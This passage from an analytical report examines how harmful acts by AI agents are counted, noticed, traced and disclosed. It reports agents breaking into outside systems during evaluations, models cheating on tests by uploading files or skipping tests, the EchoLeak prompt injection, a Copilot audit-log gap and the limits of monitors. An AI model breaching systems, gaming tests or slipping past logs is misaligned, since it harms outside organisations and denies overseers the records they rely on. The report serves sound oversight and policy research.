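The monitor also makes the opposite mistake and combines separate events in one entry. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* groups the attack with other cases at the same company. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. Adding up the monitor's entries therefore counts some events many times and others only as part of a combined entry.

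Duplicate entries can also carry different labels. The monitor's models label the attack as disruption of critical infrastructure in the 21 July entry and mainly as harm to property in the 25 July entry. The first of the two 28 July entries adds harm to human or fundamental rights, which the two earlier entries don't list. A count of AI incidents that harmed human rights would include the attack because of that entry.

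The table gives six ways to count the same attack. The number of platforms comes from the OECD's entry of 28 July, and the number of logged events from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Counting unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 |
| Platforms breached | 5 |
| Entries in the OECD's monitor | At least 9 |
| Reports attached to the AI Incident Database's record | 12 |
| Agents that took part | About 700 |
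| Events in the log of the attackers' actions | More than 17,000 |

The right unit to count depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what kinds of failure are possible needs one record, since 700 copies would make the other entries harder to find. Someone asking how readily agents join such an attack would want the proportion that joined, 700 out of 1,200 (58%), although the agents were in contact with one another and so were not independent cases. An insurer would probably care most about the five platforms.

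A rate needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator. One attack can be divided by the number of similar evaluations, or 700 agents by the number of agent runs. Dividing one attack by the number of agent runs would give a rate 700 times lower than dividing 700 agents by that number.

The unit of counting can even decide whether a category is empty. According to the OECD's entry of 21 July, the models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. MIT's definition of AI pursuing its own goals mentions reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, so the attack could reasonably go in that category. Adding it as one record would bring the category to nine records at most, while adding one record per agent would bring it to about 700 and make it by far the largest subdomain on the page.

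Even within the AI Incident Database, similar events don't always get the same number of records. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had each compromised a real company during cybersecurity evaluations, and editors made three records, 1627 to 1629. Google's Gemini reportedly accessed the protected systems of three companies during an evaluation, and editors made one record, 1700. Record 1633 covers both Anthropic and OpenAI agents that took unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Separate records for the Anthropic incidents may be justified, because they involved three different models. But a reader counting records would find three for Anthropic's incidents and one for Google's, even though each case affected three companies.

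### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry to record details about agents that general databases often leave out. Each record has fields for the agent's role, its autonomy, its capabilities, what set off the event and whether a safeguard held. If the source doesn't supply an answer, the curator marks it as missing rather than leaving a blank, which a reader could take to mean that the agent had no safeguards.

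The field for the agent's role separates cases that a general database could easily put together under "AI agent". The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. An AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on an AI system's output in 36, and in the other two a researcher only got a system to produce a response.

The registry also has explicit rules for what counts as one record. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they matched candidates by identifiers, shared sources or quotations, dates and similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. These rules would have combined the OECD's separate entries about Hugging Face into one record.

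The 24% share of realized harm in their main set, the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, says little about the danger of using an agent, because it depends so heavily on how the events became public. Adding up the figures in their appendix gives this breakdown:

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
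| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

Almost three-quarters of the records are disclosures or demonstrations, in which researchers normally avoid hurting anyone. If the number of these records doubled next year, with the same tiny proportion involving harm, the share of all records that involve realized harm would fall from 24% to about 15%, even though agents would be no safer. A single security-research website supplies 75 of the 336 records, and none of those involves realized harm.

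The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Realized harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 24% of those about semi-autonomous agents (such as Replit's) and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Disclosures or demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents, which helps explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues reweight the full catalogue so that every group has the same mix of disclosure types, the shares become 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones, and most of the pattern disappears. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but these records aren't enough to establish that.

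The registry's labels have had less independent checking than CSET's. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see them while reviewing all 487 records. Reviewers are more likely to accept a label they can see, so Kumar and colleagues rightly don't report a figure for agreement between coders. They flag 113 records in which the agent's role is debatable. Among records in which an agent acted, the share with realized harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how they resolve those cases.

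The researchers work for Anaconda, a software company that could benefit from a catalogue that makes agents look dangerous. They strictly separate harm from demonstrations, which works against that interest because it leaves three-quarters of the main records with no realized harm. Their choices about what to search for and include are harder for outsiders to check. They plan a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it was not running when they froze the data in September 2026.

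Improving a database's fields doesn't help when the sources lack the facts to fill them in. In 390 of the 487 records, the source doesn't show whether a safeguard worked. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

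## How an agent's harmful act comes to be noticed, or does not

An agent failure can reach a database only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to an agent. Both are harder with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot's bad answer appears on the user's screen, so the user can spot the mistake and knows what produced it. An agent may take dozens of steps between the request and the finished job, and often nobody reads them all.

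### Why nobody may notice

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's work by giving 36 participants Python programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code had no defect, a defect that caused a visible failure, or a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misinterpreted evidence of the defect. The results suggest that the mistakes people notice are a biased sample of the ones agents make, but they don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because the researchers planted the defects.

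The same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Participants also described approving commands without examining them, so even when an agent asks for permission, no one may be checking its actions.

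Experienced programmers may be more careful. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed the results. But programmers can test code, while an office worker has no equivalent test for an email that an agent has sent to the wrong client.

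Security software that looks for intruders or unusual activity would be unlikely to flag the misdirected contract either. The agent was using an employee's account with the company's permission, and sending contracts to clients was part of its job.

Sometimes the harm falls on people outside the company that runs the agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, imagine an agent told to reduce customer cancellations. It finds that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers. The customers see the harassment, but if the company looks only at its cancellation figures, the agent appears to be doing well.

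Harm can also be too small or too slow for any one person to notice. If an agent underpays 10,000 refunds by 40 cents each, customers lose $4,000 in total, but few will check their refund. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect such diffuse harms themselves and have to rely on reports from the people affected. Those people can only report a harm they know about. To anyone checking one refund at a time, the missing 40 cents would look like a rounding error. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harms which build up across many interactions stay invisible unless someone can trace an agent's actions over whole runs.

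### What automated monitors miss

Cloud companies use automated monitors to detect faults. A monitor might raise an alert when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding that humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, and take it as a sign of systematic gaps in monitoring.

The figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024, including those in Azure OpenAI, a service that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The humans who reported incidents included engineers as well as customers. In Microsoft's other cloud services, humans reported only 13.7% of incidents.

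Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of the generative-AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors had also been adapted from ones for other kinds of service. It is easy for a monitor to measure how long a model takes to answer but harder to measure whether the answer is good, so users often report bad answers themselves. False alarms also made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports about generative-AI services, compared with 3.8% for other services.

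The study is only indirect evidence about agents, because it comes from one company, has no category for agents and ends in early 2024, before many of today's agents existed. It also concerns faults in a service. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and only 14.5% invalid output. If an agent deleted a customer's files while the service ran smoothly, Microsoft's engineers might have had no incident to record.

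The study includes only incidents that a person or a monitor detected, so 38.3% is not the share of all incidents that monitors miss. If monitors reported 617 incidents, people reported 383, and another 500 went unnoticed, monitors would have caught 41% of all incidents, not 62%. The study doesn't measure how many incidents went unnoticed. Monitors designed to detect outages are poor at detecting a system that runs smoothly while doing the wrong thing, and this seems likely to apply to agents too.

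### Tracing the harm to an agent

Someone who notices the harm still has to find out that an agent caused it. In the case of the misdirected contract, one company may have developed the model, another written the scaffolding, a third provided the email service, and a fourth used the agent to deal with its clients. The email provider can see an ordinary message from a valid account. The model's developer can see the model's input and output, but not what happened to the message afterwards. The client who receives the contract sees only an attachment meant for someone else.

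Chocron and colleagues describe this as a problem of divided evidence. The victim has a record of what the agent did but can't tell which company's model it used, let alone which customer was running it. The model's vendor has logs linked to customer accounts but doesn't know which session caused the harm. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim detected and contained the intrusion, while OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in its own evaluation. It became clear whose agents were responsible only when the two investigations were connected.

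A model's name in a log doesn't show who was responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses an imagined network intrusion in which the agent identifies itself as a version of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, may not have told it to break in. Another company's model may have started the agent, or a customer may have given it the task. Until someone traces the agent to the person who sent it, a court can't assess whether that person was negligent.

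Even within one company, people can struggle to find the source of a fault. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft had to move 14.3% of its human-reported generative-AI incidents from one team to another. They also note that faulty graphics processors can make a model produce gibberish, which a user could easily mistake for a fault in the model.

Records in the AI Incident Database can make incidents look easier to trace than they are. *From Incidents to Insights* analyses 962 of them and finds that both the developer and the deployer are unknown in only 9.4%. About 80% of those involve deepfakes, which leaves fewer than 20 other records in which neither party is known. A deepfake can be recognisable as AI-generated even when nobody knows who made it. A missing file or misdirected email doesn't show that AI was involved, so it will probably never reach an AI database unless someone traces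 it to an agent.

Developers' public policies offer victims little help. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered attribution after a model or its output reaches others. NVIDIA's approach is to watermark generated content, which would not help anyone identify what had deleted a file. The other developers may do more than they describe publicly.

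Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons, and that existing methods are good enough for individual cases. Investigators can combine platform records, network logs and payment trails, and use legal powers to obtain more evidence. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, which would be too slow if agents caused incidents in large numbers. Chocron and colleagues are proposing a faster tracing system, so they have some reason to emphasise the difficulty. Even so, cost alone is likely to skew the record towards severe incidents. A company will pay for a long investigation after a major break-in, but probably not after one client receives another's contract.

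### Finding out why the agent did it

Knowing that an agent caused the harm is not the same as knowing why. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to classify the possible causes. Any of their three types could explain the misdirected contract:

- **System factors** are features of the agent's design that stay the same from one task to the next, such as its training, its scaffolding or the developer's standing instructions. For example, the scaffolding might cut off a long list of clients before the model receives it.
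- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, tools or information. The employee might have asked the agent to send the contract to "Anna" when the company had two clients of that name.
- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in observing information, understanding it, deciding what to do or carrying out the decision. The agent might have had the right address and a clear instruction but still chosen the wrong client.

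Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe errors visible in an agent's behaviour, without assuming the agent has a human-like mind. The causes can also combine: an ambiguous instruction may lead to a misunderstanding that better scaffolding would have caught.

The client receives the same email in all these cases, so an investigator needs information from inside the system to tell the cases apart. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, which include the user's request, any files or web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation shows how the developer built the agent and what changed between versions. Information about tools shows what the agent could access, what the tools returned and whether they produced errors. For instance, a log might show that the client list was incomplete when it reached the model, and the documentation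 could then show whether the scaffolding normally shortened such lists.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that researchers demonstrated in June 2025. EchoLeak was a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but the public advisories left out information needed to explain it.

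| Question | What the public record showed | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't the safeguards stop the attack? | The scaffolding failed to filter the email or block the leak | Documentation of the safeguards |
| What kinds of email would trigger the leak? | An attacker could place hidden instructions in an inbox Copilot could read | Logs of the emails and intermediate prompts |
| Did the model mistake the hidden instructions for the user's, or identify them as malicious and still comply? | Either was possible | The model's reasoning traces |
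| How much risk remained after the fix? | Microsoft had addressed the reported flaw | Change logs and details of the new safeguards |

Anyone counting incidents would also want to know whether an attacker had used the flaw before Microsoft fixed it. The attack didn't require the user to click on anything, so a victim might not have noticed it. The evidence would have to come mainly from Microsoft's or its customers' logs.

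Full access doesn't guarantee an explanation, though. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even OpenAI could say only that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

### When logs make agents easier to watch

In principle, an agent's harmful act is easier to observe than a person's. An employee who emails the wrong contract leaves a copy of the message but no record of their thinking, whereas an agent can leave a record of every file it opened and every command it ran, often with written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. When an agent runs on a vendor's model, the vendor can also link each request to an account. These records are a serious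 argument against assuming that most agent failures must stay hidden.

An audit log can reveal an agent's harmful act only if it records that act. In August 2025, Zack Korman publicised a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot use a file without the audit log recording the file's name, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes the flaw as reportedly allowing access without any log entry. Either way, a company relying on that log could have concluded that nobody had used a confidential file when Copilot had. Even when a log records an action, it may show only the employee's account, leaving it unclear whether the employee or the agent acted.

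Somebody also has to keep the log long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A client who found the stray contract after six weeks would have missed the default period. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored no data. Those customers might still have their own logs, but if they didn't, the vendor couldn't supply a copy. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside vendor has a log.

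Once an agent's act is logged, someone has to read the log. Developers use automated classifiers to search for harmful content, either in real time or in stored logs, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that a high volume of alerts can overburden the people who check them. A classifier built to detect malware or abuse would also miss a polite email with the wrong contract attached. Detecting that mistake requires comparing the agent's action with what the user wanted, which may not be in the log.

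The failure can enter a public database only if the company shares enough for others to identify what happened, though it doesn't have to publish the whole log. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share such findings, and that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from releasing details. Organisations also lack a dedicated, secure system for sharing detailed incident data with each other.

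## Who discloses agent incidents, under what duties, and how late

A company that traces harm to its own AI agent may be the only party that knows the agent caused it. If an agent sends a client the wrong contract, for example, the client may delete it, and colleagues may blame the employee whose account the agent used. No database can record the incident as the agent's unless the company discloses it. Whether the company does so depends partly on what it could lose and partly on whether the law requires a report.

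### Why companies keep quiet

When Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, he hoped that companies would contribute records of their own failures, since they have the engineers and the logs. Eight years later, they have not done so on the scale he wanted, which he attributes mainly to legal risk. Anyone suing for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record describes one in writing. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, so a company's frank internal account of what an agent did could become evidence against it. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

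This argument applies even to internal records, well before anyone considers publishing. A company that fears legal discovery has a reason to investigate an incident less thoroughly or to file it as an ordinary bug. McGregor says many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. That could make agents safer while leaving outsiders with no incident records to count.

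McGregor gives no figures for how many incidents companies have withheld. Litigants can also obtain bug reports through discovery, so avoiding the word "incident" offers limited protection. But his account fits the databases' contents, which come mostly from journalists, courts and the public.

An agent that breaks into someone else's computer creates a more specific legal risk. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, may be relevant to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. If an agent misused a platform, breach of the platform's terms may be the easiest claim to bring. A developer that discloses such an incident is therefore describing conduct that could lead to a lawsuit.

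Companies that merely use agents have even less reason to publish. Announcing that an agent sent one client's contract to another would embarrass the company, and journalists are unlikely to have asked about it. Yet nobody else can publish what an agent did inside such a company's systems, as a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article.

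Some delays are easier to justify. A company may need to close a security hole before describing it publicly, and the people affected may deserve to hear first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told the code-sharing platform GitHub about its agents' misconduct before publishing its report. GitHub suspended an account that an agent had created, and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify affected users. Such work can explain a delay of days or weeks, but it doesn't justify keeping an incident secret permanently.

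Other industries have tried to make people less afraid to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to punish those responsible. The two goals call for opposite designs, because people won't volunteer a report to an agency that may fine them for it. In aviation, the regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. An AI developer that reports its own agent has no comparable protection.

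### Why they sometimes publish

A company gains little by staying silent about an incident once the victim has disclosed it. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack on Hugging Face, which had already announced the intrusion. Anthropic disclosed its own agents' break-ins on 30 July, and AISI published its report on 4 August. The sequence suggests that one disclosure makes others more likely, perhaps because companies expect admitting a problem to hurt them less when a competitor has one too, and concealing it to hurt them more.

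Criticism also led OpenAI to disclose more. On 16 September it announced a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, and described six incidents it had never reported. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company had faced complaints about how slowly it disclosed incidents from internal safety testing. Under the framework, OpenAI's researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company may tell the public before an investigation ends. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, but for now its own staff choose what to release.

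OpenAI justified the change by arguing that decisions about AI development need evidence outsiders can examine. Its head of alignment research said at the same time that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. A company that wants industry-wide rules has a reason to publish evidence that they are needed. An account of a break-in also advertises how capable a model is. Neither motive makes a disclosure false, but both favour disclosing dramatic events at leading developers over incidents such as an agent emailing the wrong client.

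### Would a developer have to report a harmless break-in?

Incident reporting laws use different definitions, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same invented case. A developer gives an unreleased agent a cybersecurity exercise on a misconfigured network. The agent reaches the internet, enters a small company's server, reads some files and leaves. It deletes nothing, and the server keeps working.

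**EU AI Act.** Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an event qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

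The break-in probably doesn't qualify, partly because an unreleased test agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system on the EU market. If the files contained personal data, a regulator might see a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, but near misses don't count. Providers must report a qualifying disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 days and any other qualifying incident within 15 days.

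Digital Policy Alert lists the Article 73 reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, has postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The dates are compatible if Article 73 already applies but few companies will have to report under it until the first high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

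Even then, some agent incidents may not fit the reporting rules. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes each incident in a single event. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. If two companies' agents produced a similar result, each company could argue that its own agent had worked normally.

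**EU code of practice.** The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice explains how. For serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, developers have five days to report after learning of their model's involvement. The invented break-in is closer to this description than to anything in Article 73's list, though the developer could argue that reading a few files wasn't serious.

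Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, reports that OpenAI submitted a report that the AI Act may not have required. A developer that reports when unsure whether it must gives regulators more information, but it also makes report counts harder to interpret, because a company with many reports might have more dangerous agents than its competitors or might just be more cautious about its legal duties.

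California's SB 53 law requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-in doesn't fit any of these three categories.

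The fourth category applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An agent that altered its logs to hide a break-in might qualify. The agent in the example only used a connection that someone had left open, so its developer would probably not have to report it.

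New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition, so it doesn't cover a harmless break-in either. The definition is still broader than the one in an earlier version of the act, which tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents, which they call "super intelligence" (SI). The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator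 has set on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming such an incident.

The break-in fits this definition much better than it fits the laws, because the definition concerns what the agent did and requires no harm. But whether it qualifies depends on the word "uninstructed". According to TechRadar, Anthropic's models had been in a similar position, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If an operator tells an agent to break into a simulated company and it breaks into a real one, a lawyer could argue that it did what it was told. The better reading is that the operator never authorised an attack on an outsider, but companies could reasonably disagree.

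The definition also excludes actions directed by an adversary. If the agent had entered the server because of malicious instructions hidden on a web page, the same break-in would not be a control incident. Separating attacks from control incidents makes sense for engineers, who need different defences against each, but a count of control incidents would leave out many of the attacks in the Agent Incident Registry.

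The practices create no legal duty. They ask developers to notify the organisations affected and, after making any report the law requires, to share details voluntarily with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. NIST isn't a regulator, which may help, since Wei and Heim found that people are more willing to report to an agency that can't punish them. But CSET found that American healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting led to missing incidents and to data that nobody could properly compare.

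H.R. 9333, a bill in the US House of Representatives, seeks to define a wide range of terms, including accidents, hazards, failures and security incidents, and to open a path to federal incident reporting. It creates no duty unless it becomes law. McGregor described the bill on 23 June 2026, when it was about a week old, noting that it begins with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over its terms and thresholds.

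The table shows how these rules apply to the invented break-in. I​t leaves out H.R. 9333.

| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Who receives reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not | National authorities or the AI Office | No automatic publication |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, if the breach is serious | The AI Office | No automatic publication |
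| California's SB 53 | Probably not | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary without names |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | New York State | No automatic publication |
| US voluntary practices | No, but they encourage it | Affected organisations, NIST and the NSA | Whatever the developer chooses to share |

The AI Office's role in the first row is new. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus gives the Office exclusive supervision of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. An agent that a model developer builds and sells itself would normally fall under the AI Office, while one that a smaller company builds on someone else's model might not.

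California gives developers 15 days to report incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents through a hotline. California exempts the reports it receives from its public records law, so even if developers report every incident on time, someone searching the AI Incident Database might find none of them.

The US practices are more open in principle. They recommend giving the public details "where appropriate" and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for pairing confidential technical reports with public summaries, because full details of an exploit could help attackers. A public summary would be enough for most databases if it gave the agent's task, what the agent did beyond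 that task, and the result.

The company that owns the server might also report the break-in to CISA or the police as an ordinary intrusion, without knowing that an agent was responsible. The report would then appear in official statistics as a cyberattack and would not be counted as an agent incident.

### How long disclosure took

Several incidents that became public between July and September 2026 had happened months earlier. Where only the month of an event is known, the table shows a range that covers every possible date.

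| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to cheat on a test | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | 320–350 days |
| An OpenAI agent puts task files on the public internet | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 139–168 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three companies | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 91–120 days for the earliest |
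| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May 2026 | September 2026 | About four months |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | September 2026 | 84 days until OpenAI told Australia |
| Agents in AISI's tests act against real projects and people | July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 4–34 days |

In the first two incidents, agents uploaded files to the internet rather than breaking into systems. In October 2025 OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public information. When the model couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. In April 2026 a group of agents was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files. They had trouble passing files to one another, so one agent uploaded them and sent the others a link. Neither incident had an obvious victim who might have complained,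 and both stayed out of public view until OpenAI chose to describe them.

The Medicare case did have an outside victim, Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach on 18 June, which puts the notification on 10 September. TechRadar warns that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. With that retention period, Services Australia would have had six days left to save its records from the day of the breach. The companies that Gemini breached would already have lost theirs, unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves or kept logs for longer.

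Each delay combines the time the developer took to discover the incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. Better monitoring shortens the first period, and stricter disclosure rules shorten the second. For example, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and according to TechRadar nobody detected it for 72 days, until about 28 September.

Legal deadlines don't limit such a gap, because they generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If a 15-day rule had covered the police tip, Anthropic could have reported it 87 days after the event and still been on time. A developer that rarely checks its agents' actions may even meet its deadlines more easily, because it discovers fewer incidents to report.

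AISI reported much faster than the companies did. It had no product to protect, and it was already examining the runs as part of its work. Its report shows that investigating an agent's actions against outsiders and warning those affected doesn't have to take months, though one case from a public body doesn't show that companies could always match its speed.

### What the databases held on 30 June 2026

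The delays let us test what an empty category would have meant on a particular date. A researcher who searched the AI Incident Database on 30 June 2026 for agents that broke into outside systems during tests would have found none of the Anthropic, Google or Medicare break-ins.

The record numbers confirm this for Anthropic and Google. The Anthropic break-ins are records 1627 to 1629 and Google's is record 1700, all higher than record 1587, which dates from 8 July at the earliest. The Medicare case could not have been there either, since Australia didn't hear about it until September. The other catalogues would not have helped with these cases. The OECD's monitor depends on news articles, and journalists could not yet report what the companies had not disclosed. Kumar and colleagues did not freeze the data for their registry until more than two months later.

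By then, though, Anthropic's models had breached at least one company, Gemini had breached three, and an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal. That makes at least five outside organisations. The researcher might have found an older case under another label, but could not have known about these five, so a rate based on them would have come out as zero.

These break-ins were held up at disclosure, before the AI Incident Database's editors could work on them, so better editors could not have filled the gap. More volunteers could shorten the database's backlog, but that backlog contains only public events.

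Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation, according to a TechRadar article. About half involved actions that affected an outside party. The article's author puts the true number of incidents at over 80, but this is his own tally, and his company sells security services. Some of the incidents happened after June, but the jump in public cases still reflects a change in what companies were willing to disclose, as well as any change in how agents behaved.

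### Manifold's ledger

The broadest figures on disclosure delays come from Manifold Security, an AI security company. Its ledger lists publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026, all of which took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action in an incident to public disclosure was 70 days.

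Manifold has a commercial interest in these results, because frequent incidents and poor disclosure make its services look more necessary. That is a reason to check which incidents it includes and how it dates them. The median is plausible, since most of the delays in the table above are longer.

The ledger also shows that companies reveal little when they disclose incidents. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) came with the exact model and version.

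By Manifold's count, 42 of the 59 incidents became public in or after July 2026. A single announcement can add several incidents at once, as OpenAI's did in September, so the median depends heavily on when a few companies chose to publish.

The median also understates how long disclosure takes, because the ledger can include only incidents already disclosed and so misses the slowest disclosures. Suppose nine incidents happen on 1 August 2026, and companies disclose the first after 20 days, the second after 40, and so on up to 180 days for the last. The true median is 100 days. On 30 October, 90 days later, only the first four are public, and their median delay is 50 days.

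Manifold's ledger covers more than a year, so the effect is probably smaller than in this example. But an incident that happened after 21 August could be in the ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed in less than 70 days. The calculation leaves out incidents that companies never disclose.

The release of old incidents during the summer makes the 70-day figure harder to use as a forecast. If companies have now cleared a backlog and will report new incidents promptly, the next disclosures could come much sooner. Even then, the figure could be wrong for the past, because some incidents from the same period may still be undisclosed.

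Which incidents the ledger contains also depends on how they came to light. According to Manifold, a security control caught only 11 of the 59, while 18 were found in a later review of what the agents had done. Without such a review, those 18 could easily have stayed unknown.

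## What deliberate searches for agent incidents have found

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. The public databases depend on passive reporting, in which someone has to notice an event and report it. Anthropic's review was an active search, in which staff examined a known set of agent runs for a particular kind of event, whether or not anyone had complained.

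A deliberate search can find incidents that no victim noticed. If the searchers know how many runs they examined, they can also calculate an incident rate, though it applies only to similar runs.

### Two reviews of test runs

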